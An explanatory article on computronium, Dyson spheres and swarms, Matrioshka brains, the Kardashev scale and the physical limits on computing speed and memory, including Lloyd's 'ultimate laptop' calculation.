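# Computronium, Matrioshka brains and simulated worlds as the end state of a superintelligence's resource use

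## The three ideas and the terms they rest on

Computronium is hypothetical matter arranged to compute as well as physics, or the technology of the day, allows. A Matrioshka brain is a hypothetical computer the size of a planetary system that runs on the whole output of a star. It is named after Russian nesting dolls because it consists of nested shells, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. The third idea concerns what such a machine might run. Most writers imagine minds and simulated worlds for them to live in. Together, the three ideas describe how an advanced civilisation or a superintelligence might end up using its resources. It would take its planets apart, turn the matter into computronium, arrange the computronium around its sun and fill the machine with minds.

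A superintelligence is a mind, usually an artificial one, that far outperforms the best humans at practically every kind of thinking, including science, engineering and long-range planning. In these scenarios, the superintelligence builds the machine, since the engineering is far beyond human ability, and sometimes also runs on it.

A reader can accept any one of these ideas without the others. Computronium could sit in a box on a desk or fill a computer the size of a planet. A computer around a star could use ordinary chips and spend its time on mathematics. Believing that a program could be conscious doesn't commit someone to expecting star-sized machines, or vice versa. Even an ancestor simulation, which re-creates a civilisation's own past with conscious people in it, needs a great deal of computing but no particular machine.

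### Bits, energy and heat

Two numbers describe the size of a computer. The first is its memory, in bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A million bits hold roughly one book, by the rule of thumb in Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021). Estimates of everything humanity has stored range from 10^18 to 10^25 bits, depending on whether they count only text or also video and computer storage. The second is speed, in logical operations per second. A logical operation is the smallest step of a computation, in which the machine takes one or two bits and produces another by a fixed rule. AND, for instance, gives 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Any ordinary program runs as a very long series of such steps.

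Running the steps takes energy. Physicists measure energy in joules, and power, the rate at which energy flows, in watts; one watt is one joule per second. A resting human body uses about 100 W, and civilisation used about 1.7 × 10^13 W in 2015. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10^26 W, the usual reference point for the power of a star-sized machine. In one second it emits as much energy as humanity would use in about 700,000 years at the 2015 rate. About one part in two billion of the Sun's output falls on the Earth.

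A machine makes the energy it uses less concentrated but never destroys it, and physicists measure this loss of concentration as an increase in entropy. Roughly, an object's entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of its atoms would look the same from outside. The formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The total entropy of a closed system can rise but practically never falls.

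Heat Q at temperature T carries entropy Q/T, where T is in kelvins, measured from absolute zero (−273 °C). A joule of cool heat therefore carries more entropy than a joule of hot heat. The astronomer Jason Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, suggests thinking of an engine as a device that reallocates entropy. The engine takes in hot energy, which carries little entropy, then expels all of that entropy with part of the energy at a lower temperature, leaving the rest of the energy free for work. Sunlight leaves the Sun at about 5,800 K. Heat at 290 K, the temperature of a cool room, carries twenty times as much entropy per joule, so an ideal engine would have to expel only a twentieth of the energy to remove all the entropy that came in.

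In empty space there is no air or water to carry heat off, so a machine has to shed it by glowing. A black body is an idealised object that absorbs all the light that falls on it, and the glow of such an object depends only on its temperature. The power it radiates is P = σAT^4, where A is its surface area and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 in standard units. Doubling the temperature multiplies the power by sixteen. The typical wavelength of the glow shrinks as the temperature rises: about half a micron for the Sun, which is visible light, and about ten microns for something at room temperature, which is infrared. (A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre.)

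### The Dyson sphere

The idea of enclosing a star comes from Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), in which a galaxy-wide society surrounds each of its suns with "a gauze of light traps", so the galaxy looks dimmer from outside. The society also rings its stars with artificial worlds, breaks up unsuitable stars for their energy and unites its members by telepathy into a single mind.

The physicist Freeman Dyson credited Stapledon and turned the idea into a proposal for astronomers. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of the traces that alien technology might leave, places it alongside suggestions from the same couple of years to listen for interstellar signals and to look for interstellar probes. Dyson's proposal had the advantage that it did not depend on aliens wanting to communicate.

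Dyson (1960), in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, started from the growth of human industry, which then ran on roughly 10^13 W. At 1 per cent a year, it would grow by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years, a very short time in the life of a star. The only supplies in the solar system on that scale are the Sun's light and Jupiter's mass. Taking Jupiter apart would require about as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's matter would form a layer two to three metres thick, which Dyson thought was enough to live on and to hold the machinery for catching the sunlight. Astronomers outside the sphere would see, instead of a star, a dark object about as wide as the Earth's orbit, at 200 to 300 K, radiating in the infrared at around ten microns.

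Dyson was describing a habitat, and his paper does not discuss computing. He argued only that other solar systems might have developed this way, not that ours would, yet a few paragraphs later he expected to find "any intelligent species" in such a biosphere within a few thousand years of industrialising, barring accidents. His arithmetic shows that steady growth would lead to this result, but the assumption that growth stays steady for 3,000 years came from Malthus, the economist who held that populations expand until resources stop them.

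### Why a swarm and not a shell

Dyson wrote of a "shell", and people took the word literally. In the mailing-list message *Re: Dyson shell redux*, Robert Bradbury (2001), who named the Matrioshka brain, thought Dyson's paper rather poorly written on this point and recalled that a science magazine had turned the idea into a "hollow ball" within a couple of weeks. Dyson corrected the impression the same year his paper appeared. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, quotes his reply that a solid shell would be "mechanically impossible" and that he had imagined a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star".

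One problem Wright finds with the solid version is that nothing holds it in place. A uniform hollow sphere exerts no net gravitational pull on an object inside it, so the star exerts no net pull on the sphere, and once nudged, the sphere will drift until it hits the star. The pressure of sunlight also adds up to zero, so it doesn't help. Thrusters could in principle hold the sphere in place, but Wright roughly estimates that a shell as heavy as Jupiter could keep its position for ten million years only if no giant planet lay within ten times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Builders who had used up the planets for material would not have that problem.

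The worse trouble is buckling. Take a shell of radius R, thickness d and density ρ around a star of mass M. The star's gravity presses on each square metre of it with a force of GMρd/R^2, where G is the gravitational constant. A thin sphere buckles once the pressure on it passes roughly E(d/R)^2, where E measures the stiffness of the material. For the shell to survive, the buckling pressure must be the larger of the two, and R then drops out of the comparison:

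E ≥ GMρ/d

So making the shell bigger or smaller doesn't help. A shell ten metres thick and as dense as water would need a stiffness of about 10^13 gigapascals, and the strongest known material, a form of carbon called carbyne, falls short by a factor of about a billion. Wright also tries a thicker, lighter shell, 100 kilometres deep and a tenth as dense as water. The shortfall is still a factor of about ten thousand, and at the Earth's distance the shell would weigh 1.4 times as much as the Sun, so its own gravity would be the main force crushing it. The only exception is a film of about 0.8 grams per square metre, comparable to the thinnest gold leaf, on which the push of sunlight cancels the pull of gravity, though the film would still drift.

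A swarm avoids these problems because each piece is in orbit and needs no support. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) bases its case more on construction and repair. Builders can launch collectors one at a time and use some of the power from the early ones to make more. A comet that would bring down a rigid shell would destroy only a few collectors in a swarm. Critics have objected that a spherical swarm isn't stable either. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), an infrared search for such objects, answers that the pieces could steer, perhaps with sails that catch sunlight.

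A swarm also doesn't need a master plan. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) suggests that one could arise from many independent subcultures, each wanting more energy than before, and Wright's 2023 paper compares the result to a forest that closes its canopy without anyone deciding that it should. The solar panels in Earth orbit could loosely be counted as humanity's start on a swarm. Wright estimates their total area at very roughly a tenth of a square kilometre, which blocks about 10^-19 of the Sun's light.

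Astronomers now use "Dyson sphere" for any collection of artificial material around a star, whatever its shape or purpose, if the material gives off a lot of waste heat. They use "Dyson swarm" when the difference from a solid shell matters.

### What comes in must go out

Whatever its shape, a Dyson sphere has to get rid of all the energy it catches. According to Wright's review, it can radiate the energy as heat or send it out deliberately, for instance as a laser or radio beam. Storing the energy isn't a realistic alternative over long periods. By Dyson's figure, even pulling Jupiter apart against its own gravity would absorb only 800 years of the Sun's output, while a star like the Sun shines for billions of years.

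The rule is especially strict for a computer. A power station delivers its useful output somewhere else, and engineers normally count only the remainder as waste. A computer delivers rearranged bits, which carry away almost no energy. The sphere must therefore radiate everything it takes in, as Wright stresses in the 2023 paper. A computer that ran on the Sun's entire output would itself radiate 3.8 × 10^26 W, but at a longer wavelength.

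The black-body law then relates the sphere's temperature to its size. A complete sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, radiating from its outer surface, settles at about 393 K, hotter than boiling water. At twice the distance, where Dyson put his, it settles at about 277 K, a few degrees above freezing. The temperature falls only with the square root of the radius, so a sphere around the Sun would need a radius of about a third of a light-year to approach 2.7 K, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space.

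### The Kardashev scale

The name "Dyson sphere" apparently first appeared in print in 1964, in a paper by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who used it as an example in a ranking of civilisations by power. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) reproduces his wording, and in watts it comes to this:

| Type | Kardashev's description | Power |
|---|---|---|
| I | close to the level of the Earth in 1964 | about 4 × 10^12 W |
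| II | able to harness the energy of its own star | about 4 × 10^26 W |
| III | in possession of energy on the scale of its galaxy | about 4 × 10^37 W |

The steps are very uneven, and in 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan suggested a smoother version with decimals, in which the type is K = (log10 P − 6)/10, with P in watts. Each whole number then represents ten billion times the power of the one before. Humanity was at 0.72 in 2015, and the full output of the Sun corresponds to 2.06. Like Dyson, Kardashev assumed growth of 1 per cent a year, and he calculated that a civilization would go from Type I to Type II in 3,200 years and to Type III in 5,800.

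The scale measures how much power a civilisation uses, whatever the purpose. A swarm of habitats full of farms could be Type II, and a Matrioshka brain around a Sun-like star would be too.

### Permitted, chosen, good

In 1960 Dyson had expected any intelligent species to build a biosphere around its star. He took a more careful position in 1966, when he set out to work out the biggest things that physics and engineering allow and declined to discuss who would want to build them or why. His rule, which Wright quotes, was that there is "nothing so big nor so crazy" that one technological society in a million might not feel driven to do it, provided it is physically possible.

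The physics in the two papers is much the same, but the claim about motive changed. Claims about physics and claims about motive need different support. Calculation can show whether physics permits a computer around a star. Dyson called his own methods "crude and clumsy", but such methods are enough to prove the point because a better method can only make construction easier. Whether an agent would choose to build one depends on what the agent wants and what else it could do with the same matter. Calculations about stiffness or waste heat don't bear on that choice, though finding no such structures in the sky might.

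A further claim, outside the scope of Dyson's 1960 argument, is that such an end state would be good. That depends on whether the minds in the machine would be conscious, what their lives would be like and what the builders destroyed to make room for them. This claim is separate from the claim about choice, because a superintelligence might convert a solar system into computers for its own reasons and leave nobody better off. A civilisation might also judge a Matrioshka brain full of happy minds to be the best possible use of a star and still never build one.

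## Computronium: matter arranged to compute

### The origin of the word

The word "computronium" was in print by 17 February 1990, when Science News ran the feature *Computronium*, subtitled "The 'Element' That Imitates". In August 1991, *Science* published Ivan Amato's report "Speculating in Precious Computronium". The idea came from Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who wanted a material that could model almost any real object. In a 1991 paper, they called it "programmable matter".

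Programmable matter in this sense is a large grid of simple computing cells, each of which exchanges signals only with its nearest neighbours. It is a physical version of a cellular automaton, a mathematical model in which each cell holds a few bits and all cells change by the same rule. Margolus's 1998 chapter *Crystalline Computation* gives an example on a chessboard with a 0 or a 1 on every square. First, each white square flips if exactly two of its four neighbours are 1s, and otherwise stays the same. Then the black squares follow the same rule. A flip doesn't change how many neighbours differ from the square, so the total number of differing neighbour pairs on the board stays constant, much as energy does in an isolated system. Applying the rule to the same colour twice in a row undoes the change, so the whole history can be run backwards. Even this simple rule produces waves, because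 the boundary between a region of 0s and a region of 1s can vibrate forever.

Margolus built hardware this way for a practical reason: signals take time to cross a machine, so parts that exchange data quickly have to sit close together. Computer designers can hide this constraint from programmers only up to a point. In a grid of cells, each cell connects only to its neighbours, so the grid needs no long wires and can grow indefinitely. Margolus (1993), in *CAM-8*, claimed that only machines with this local structure can reach the greatest density of computation physics allows.

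The two men developed CAM-8, a cellular automata machine, between 1987 and 1993. Toffoli (2020), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists $2.8 million in funding for it from DARPA, the American defence research agency, and dates the first working units to 1992. The machine divided a simulated grid equally among its processors, which ran in lockstep and kept the cells' values in ordinary memory chips. It alternated between two steps. First it shifted whole sheets of bits across the grid, each sheet in its own direction. Then it looked up each site's new combination of bits in a table and wrote back the result. CAM-8 was therefore a simulator of programmable matter built from conventional chips, not a new material.

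Margolus estimated that it was a thousand times as cost-effective as a supercomputer for this kind of work, but it had little impact. Modeling fluids as cells turned out to work poorly for turbulent flow. Researchers already had supercomputers with software they knew, and funding for parallel machines dried up. The phrase "programmable matter" no longer refers mainly to computing. Chen (2021) says it now means materials that change their shape, elasticity or electrical properties on cue, such as a sheet that folds itself into a small walking robot.

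It is uncertain who coined "computronium", but the most likely candidate is Margolus or someone close to him. In the 1998 chapter, he predicted that the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future would be crystals of identical computing elements. He wrote that if the elements were the size of molecules, a small chunk of this "computeronium" (his spelling) would outdo all the world's computers of the time combined. Where he used the word, he cited his own 1992 chapter in the proceedings of the Foresight Institute's first conference on nanotechnology.

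The wider meaning was in use by then on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. In November 1998 a reader asked Eugene Leitl, a regular contributor, whether he had invented "computronium", his word for "optimized computational matters". Leitl (1998) replied by quoting Margolus's passage. Bradbury (2002), in *Computronium*, credited the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas with inventing the word in May 1999, nine years after the *Science News* headline, and asked whether anyone knew of an older use.

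### Two senses of "best"

Bradbury's message quotes two definitions of computronium. Leitl defines it loosely as "Matter supporting computation, especially artificial substances suitable for high efficiency computation". The definition in a glossary by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of artificial intelligence, requires matter made into "an optimized, maximally efficient computer".

"Maximally efficient" can mean either the best arrangement of matter that physics permits or the best that a given technology can make, which in 1950 was a rack of vacuum tubes. The first standard does not change as technology improves. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, put bounds on a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that meets it.

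Yudkowsky's entry combines both senses. He lets what counts as computronium vary with the level of technology, but he thinks a computer made of molecular rods that slide and block each other is probably too primitive to qualify, because each rod uses hundreds or thousands of atoms. His more typical example is a three-dimensional cellular automaton in which every atom has a computational role. On a strict reading of the second sense, rod computers would qualify in any society that couldn't build anything better.

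The prediction that a superintelligence will turn planets into computronium is stronger in the first sense of the word than in the second. In the second sense, it means only that the superintelligence would build the best computers it could out of a great deal of matter. The first sense adds that these computers would reach the limits of physics, and nobody knows whether engineering can achieve that.

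### Best by which measure

Both senses of "computronium" also need a measure of how well matter computes. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999), a review of the limits on planet-sized computers, lists four factors: how densely a machine packs memory and processors, how fast each element switches, how long signals take to cross the machine, and how it gets energy and sheds heat. These factors conflict, because packing everything close together shortens the delays and makes energy easy to deliver but traps the heat.

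Sandberg's calculation for a solid sphere of diamond shows that two of these measures lead to different designs. The sphere's weight produces a pressure at its centre of P = 2πGρ²R²/3, where R is the radius, ρ the density and G the gravitational constant. Once P passes about 1.6 × 10^11 newtons per square metre, the bonds between the carbon atoms fail. A sphere of ordinary diamond reaches that pressure at a radius of about 9,760 km, roughly 1.5 times the Earth's.

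If the builders use a material half as dense that can bear the same pressure, the radius can double, because the formula depends on ρ times R. Mass is proportional to ρR³, so it quadruples, and so does the memory if each bit takes the same number of atoms.

| | Ordinary diamond | Half the density |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest radius | 9,760 km | 19,520 km |
| Mass | 2.3 Earths | 9.2 Earths |
| Relative memory | 1 | 4 |
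| Time for light to cross | 0.065 s | 0.13 s |

The lighter sphere is better for an archive because it holds four times as much, but the denser one may be better for a single mind that has to act as a whole. Sandberg estimates that a humanlike mind running at human speed could extend about 30,000 km before signal delays began to slow it down. The dense sphere is within that limit at 19,520 km across, while the lighter one exceeds it at about 39,000 km. Signal delays would limit a faster mind more. A processor that takes one step per nanosecond completes 65 million steps while light crosses the dense sphere and 130 million while it crosses the lighter one.

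The assumption about strength is generous, because diamond full of holes would be weaker than solid diamond. But if strength fell in proportion to density, the lighter sphere could still be about 1.4 times as wide and hold about 1.4 times as much, so the conflict would remain in a milder form. Neither design accounts for heat, which could rule out both.

The best design also depends on what the computer is for. Margolus wanted a uniform crystal, with any irregularity confined to the program, because identical elements are easier to design, build and test. Bradbury thought of computronium as special-purpose hardware that its owner keeps rebuilding for each new problem, and called it "living computational matter". Rebuilding saves time when designing, building and running the special machine takes less time than doing the job on the existing one. If the special machine is a hundred times faster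 but takes a year to design and build, it saves time only on jobs that would otherwise take more than about a year and four days. Rare elements make rebuilding harder. Bradbury's example is a quantum computer full of gadolinium, which its owner would have to convert back into sodium to cool the next design. Where such changes are impractical, he expected builders to fall back on general-purpose hardware, which would be closer to Margolus's crystal.

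### How densely matter can store bits

Memory per cubic centimetre is the easiest of these measures to compare across materials. Sandberg collected estimates for ordinary matter and for two kinds of matter found in dead stars. The first row below gives a present-day value for comparison.

| Material | What stores a bit | Bits per cm³ |
|---|---|---|
| Two-terabyte microSD card | trapped electric charge | about 10^14 |
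| Molecular memory | a hydrogen or fluorine atom on a carbon chain | about 5 × 10^21 |
| Degenerate matter | a carbon-12 or carbon-13 nucleus | up to 10^29 |
| Nuclear matter | a few quarks or larger particles | up to 10^40, if stable structures exist |

Two-terabyte microSD cards, among the densest memory on sale in 2025, hold 1.6 × 10^13 bits in about a sixth of a cubic centimetre. Much of that volume is packaging, so the chips alone are denser. Even with its packaging, the card exceeds the limit of 10^12 bits that Sandberg's review gave for memories based on a light-sensitive protein, a technology that looked promising in 1999.

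The molecular figure comes from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. His memory would be a chain of carbon atoms in which hydrogen at a given position means one value and fluorine the other. He estimated that it would need about ten atoms per bit, allowing for packing and the machinery that reads the chain. DNA needs 32, so chemistry already stores information at a roughly similar density, though without Drexler's reading machinery. His memory would be about fifty million times denser than the microSD card, so two litres would hold 10^25 bits.

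Degenerate matter is the material of white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars like the Sun, where gravity has squeezed atoms together until a cubic centimetre weighs about a tonne. Storing one bit per carbon nucleus would give roughly 10^29 bits per cubic centimetre. Sandberg thought it less obvious that such matter could also compute. Degenerate matter needs the pressure inside the star to hold it together, so a piece taken out would fly apart.

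The figure for nuclear matter, the material of neutron stars, is much less reliable. Sandberg's limit of 10^40 bits per cubic centimetre fits the density he gives, 10^17 grams per cubic centimetre. The usual figure is a few times 10^14 grams per cubic centimetre, and 10^17 is about right in kilograms per cubic metre. At the lower density, one bit per particle gives around 10^38 bits per cubic centimetre. Storing even that much would require stable structures to write on. Most of a neutron star is probably a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, which Sandberg considered unsuitable for storage. He thought mixtures of nuclear matter and free quarks were more promising, since they might form droplets, rods and sheets, but whether any of these would last was unknown.

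Bradbury made a similar objection to the neutron-star matter and even stranger substances in Yudkowsky's glossary, some of which were plainly jokes. He wrote that real computronium has to last and that its users need a way to get data in and out. Of the materials in the table, only the microSD card has met both requirements.

### A brain, a data centre and a rock

A rock is the hardest of the three to rule out. Margolus (2003), in *Looking at Nature*, argues that nature is a lot like a computer because every finite physical system has a finite number of distinct states and moves between them at a finite rate. By E = mc², a kilogram of rock also has as much energy as Lloyd's one-kilogram machine.

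Sandberg's requirement for general computation excludes the rock. A computer must be able to reliably turn any stored pattern into any other. Nobody can set a rock's atoms to a chosen pattern and get a chosen answer out, so the rock isn't computronium in either sense, however active its atoms are.

The brain computes, and Sandberg uses it as evidence that slow, inefficient parts can make a very powerful machine if enough of them work at once. But it falls well short of the physical limit, because its signals travel at about 100 metres per second, three million times slower than light, and evolution could use only the materials available to living things. The second sense also fits the brain awkwardly because no technology made it, even though it still does more per watt on some tasks than anything engineers can build. Leitl's definition would include the brain, since "especially artificial"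 does not exclude natural matter.

Engineers designed the chips in a data centre to compute, and the best of them are computronium in the second sense. But most of the building is air, concrete, cabling and cooling equipment, so it does relatively little computing per cubic metre. The cooling has to be counted because the chips would fail without it. A data centre does well on computing per dollar, which is not on Sandberg's list. A builder with a planet's worth of material and no budget limit might design something quite different.

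### Computronium and grey goo

Stories about machines converting the Earth often confuse computronium with "grey goo", a phrase Drexler introduced in *Engines of Creation* (1986) for tiny machines that keep copying themselves out of whatever matter they find. Grey goo's defining feature is uncontrolled replication. It needs only enough computing to make the next copy, and it could consume a planet without ever running a useful program. Computronium need not replicate; Margolus's crystal, for example, would stay the size its builders made it.

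Computronium gets confused with self-copying machines because such machines are an obvious way to build a very large amount of anything. A superintelligence might release replicators to take a planet apart and assemble computronium from the pieces, then shut the replicators down. It would choose separately what to run on the computronium, except with hedonium, which is matter arranged specifically to produce pleasure or value.

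## The limits on speed and storage

Computronium, in the strict sense, is matter that computes as well as physics permits, so the idea depends on physics setting some limit. Quantum mechanics and the theory of black holes both appear to set one. These limits depend only on a machine's energy and size, so they apply whatever the machine is made of.

### Energy and speed

In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann argued that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. For one kilogram, the limit is 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. A machine must represent its bits physically, for example as different energy levels. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that nobody can tell two levels apart within a time t unless they differ by at least h/t. A machine with total energy E would then have room for at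 most Et/h levels, and its energy can't exceed mc².

As Lloyd explains, the uncertainty principle sets no minimum time for measuring an energy precisely, and Bremermann's formula was about communicating bits, not computing with them. Sandberg opens his discussion of speed with the physicist Rolf Landauer's warning against publishing back-of-the-napkin arguments based on E = h/t.

The principle does limit how fast a system can change. Physicists call two quantum states orthogonal if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. A bit that flips from 0 to 1 has to reach an orthogonal state, or a reader might mistake the new value for the old one. In 1945, Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm showed that this takes at least h/(4ΔE), where ΔE is the spread in the system's energy. Their result did not set a maximum speed, because a system with a modest average energy can have an arbitrarily large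 spread.

In 1998, Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, supplied the ceiling with a bound based on the average energy E:

t ≥ h/4E

The proof is short. Any quantum state is a blend of components with definite energies E_n, and each component turns like a clock hand, making E_n/h turns per second. If p_n is the share of component n, the overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is S = Σ p_n e^(−2πiE_n t/h). The two states are orthogonal when S = 0. Margolus and Levitin applied the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x from zero up, to each term and added the results:

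Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, which leaves 4Et/h ≥ 1. This means the hands can't cancel out until they have made a quarter turn on average.

An equal superposition of a state with zero energy and a state with energy 2E reaches this limit exactly, but it only flips back and forth between two states. A system that passes through a long series of different states can reach at most 2E/h of them per second, half the flipping rate. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined the two bounds and found that if the energy spread equals the average energy, some states meet both bounds exactly.

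The proof assumes an isolated system and measures E from the lowest energy the system can have. If something prevents the energy from falling below a certain level, Margolus and Levitin measure from that level instead. This condition greatly affects what a kilogram of matter can do.

### Size, energy and memory

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on memory in 1981. A system of total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

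I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π. For a mass of M kilograms and a radius in metres, that is 2.6 × 10^43 × MR. A proton could hold 44 bits by Sandberg's calculation.

The argument starts from the entropy of a black hole, S = kc³A/4ħG, where A is the area of its horizon. When an object falls in, its entropy disappears from the outside world. The horizon must grow enough to compensate, or total entropy would fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics. Absorbing an object of energy E and radius R can increase the horizon's area by as little as 8πGRE/c⁴, which adds 2πkRE/ħc to the hole's entropy. The object therefore can't have had more entropy than that. Dividing by k ln 2, the entropy of one bit, gives the bound in bits. The gravitational constant G cancels out, which suggests that the bound also covers objects whose own gravity is negligible.

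Sandberg argues, without relying on black holes, that a system with limited energy and space has a finite number of distinguishable states. Its positions and momenta can only span a finite range, and quantum uncertainty limits how finely that range can be divided.

The bound on speed is a theorem, but Bekenstein's bound is still a conjecture. According to *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018), whether it holds depends on which systems count and how one defines their energy, radius and entropy. One counterexample assumes a very large number N of otherwise identical kinds of particle. A box containing one particle of unknown kind then has an entropy of k ln N, which grows with N although the energy stays the same. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?* (2008), Bekenstein restricted the claim to systems that have weak gravity and are complete, which means that the energy of the box counts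 too. He argued that some mechanism preserves the bound in each of several such counterexamples, including one with many particle species.

The bound is also very loose for ordinary objects. It would allow a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, 6.2 cm in radius, to hold 1.6 × 10^42 bits. *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems* (Bekenstein, 2014) derived limits for everyday matter that are usually much tighter. The holographic bound, a related limit that depends only on surface area, is looser still, at about 10^69 bits per square metre.

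### One kilogram in one litre

Lloyd calculated what these limits would mean for a computer with the mass and volume of a small laptop. He called it the "ultimate laptop". Its energy is

E = mc² = 1 kg × (3.0 × 10^8 m/s)² ≈ 9.0 × 10^16 J

and if all of it goes into flipping bits, the laptop can perform

4E/h = 4 × 9.0 × 10^16 / 6.63 × 10^-34 ≈ 5.4 × 10^50

operations per second. The number of processors makes no difference. A thousand logic gates that share the energy equally each run at a thousandth of the speed, so the total stays the same. If an operation has to take the whole machine to a new state in a long series, the limit is half as high, 2.7 × 10^50.

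The memory takes more work. The number of bits a system can store is its greatest possible entropy divided by k ln 2, so Lloyd needed to know how much entropy 9.0 × 10^16 J can have in a litre. An exact answer would require a complete theory of particles and gravity. He estimated it by treating the laptop as a box of light, since light has no rest mass to tie up energy. The energy of thermal light in a volume V is

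E = π²V(kT)⁴/(15ħ³c³)

With V = 0.001 m³, this gives kT = 8.1 × 10^-15 J, or a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 K. The entropy of thermal light is 4E/3T, here 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Other low-mass particles would raise the figure, but even 10,000 times as many kinds would only multiply it by ten.

The laptop has to be this hot because its memory is largest when its energy can be arranged in the most ways, and matter in that condition is a plasma at roughly a billion degrees. Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion or a small piece of the Big Bang. An observer who didn't know the program would see a fireball, but in one sense the heat is only apparent, because the machine's state is completely determined at every step and its entropy is therefore zero.

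Each bit could flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times a second, or some ten billion times while light crosses the litre. Distant parts of the laptop would therefore have to work almost independently, so the design suits problems that split into many separate pieces.

### The same kilogram as a black hole

A computer that has to do one step after another works better if it is smaller. The extreme case is a black hole. A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of 2Gm/c² = 1.5 × 10^-27 m, about a trillionth the radius of a proton. The table compares it with the litre of plasma and Lloyd's more modest case, a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus.

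| | Ordinary matter | Plasma in one litre | Black hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in bits | about 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 3.8 × 10^16 |
| Operations per second | about 10^40 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| Operations per bit per second | about 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^34 |

The black hole computes as fast as the plasma because it has the same energy. Its memory is smaller by a factor of more than 10^14, since a smaller space leaves fewer possible arrangements. It could hold about as much as 2,400 of the two-terabyte microSD cards on sale in 2025. The formula for the black hole's entropy gives this capacity directly, and the result equals the Bekenstein bound for that mass and radius.

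A signal needs about 1.6 × 10^-35 seconds to travel around the black hole's horizon to the far side, while a bit takes 7 × 10^-35 seconds to flip. Every bit can therefore influence every other during a single operation, and the computer is completely serial. Black holes should evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation, and smaller ones evaporate faster. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram hole would last about 10^-19 seconds, long enough for at most 10^32 operations.

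### Ceilings, not designs

Lloyd did not claim that anyone could build either machine. His largest assumption is that all of the computer's rest mass counts as energy available for computing. In experiments so far, protons and neutrons can change into each other, but their total number stays the same. If that rule is exact, a kilogram of matter at its lowest possible energy is a cold lump that still weighs almost a kilogram. Margolus and Levitin count only the energy above the lowest available level, so nearly all of the 9.0 × 10^16 J would not count. Lloyd sets the rule aside because a black hole could form inside the computer and evaporate, which would not preserve the number of protons and neutrons.

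The figure for ordinary matter does not depend on this assumption. At 10^15 operations per second, each flip needs an energy close to that of a chemical bond, and Sandberg notes that a molecular machine would start to break up beyond that rate. By the Margolus–Levitin formula, 10^40 operations per second require only about 1.7 million joules, roughly the food energy in 100 grams of sugar. Present chips are much further from the bound. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10^-16 J per operation. That energy could flip a bit in under 2 × 10^-18 seconds, but a chip running at four billion cycles per second takes 100 million times as long. Most of the gap arises because chips use huge numbers of electrons to represent each bit, which makes the chips reliable.

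Errors also limit a computer's speed, because it has to get rid of the information in them as heat. The Landauer limit sets the minimum amount of heat. The ultimate laptop can radiate heat only through its surface, so Lloyd estimates that it would overheat unless fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, the machine, which is the size of a carton of milk, would need 4 × 10^26 W, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. Lloyd therefore concludes that a real computer would have to run well below the maximum speed.

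A computer also has to move data in and out of its memory. Dividing 10^23 bits by a rate of a trillion bits per second gives about 3,000 years to read the memory once (Lloyd gives 10,000 years for reading and writing). At the same rate, reading the ultimate laptop's memory would take about 50 times the age of the universe. Faster parallel connections would help, but they would have to reach into the fireball.

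Quantum computers that store bits on atomic nuclei reach the speed bound if one counts only the energy of each nucleus's interaction with the magnetic field that flips it. Nobody knows how to control matter when all of its energy takes part in the computation. Lloyd's example of computing under extreme conditions is a collision between heavy nuclei in a particle accelerator, which he estimates performs about 10^4 operations on 10^4 bits. Experimenters could program the collision by preparing the momenta and internal states of the nuclei beforehand, but he expected this to be useful for studying nuclear collisions rather than for ordinary computing.

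### Can a computer beat the speed bound?

The Margolus–Levitin bound limits how often a system can reach an orthogonal state. Lloyd turns this into a limit on computing by counting each such change as one logical operation. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that a quantum computer can perform many operations while passing through only a few orthogonal states.

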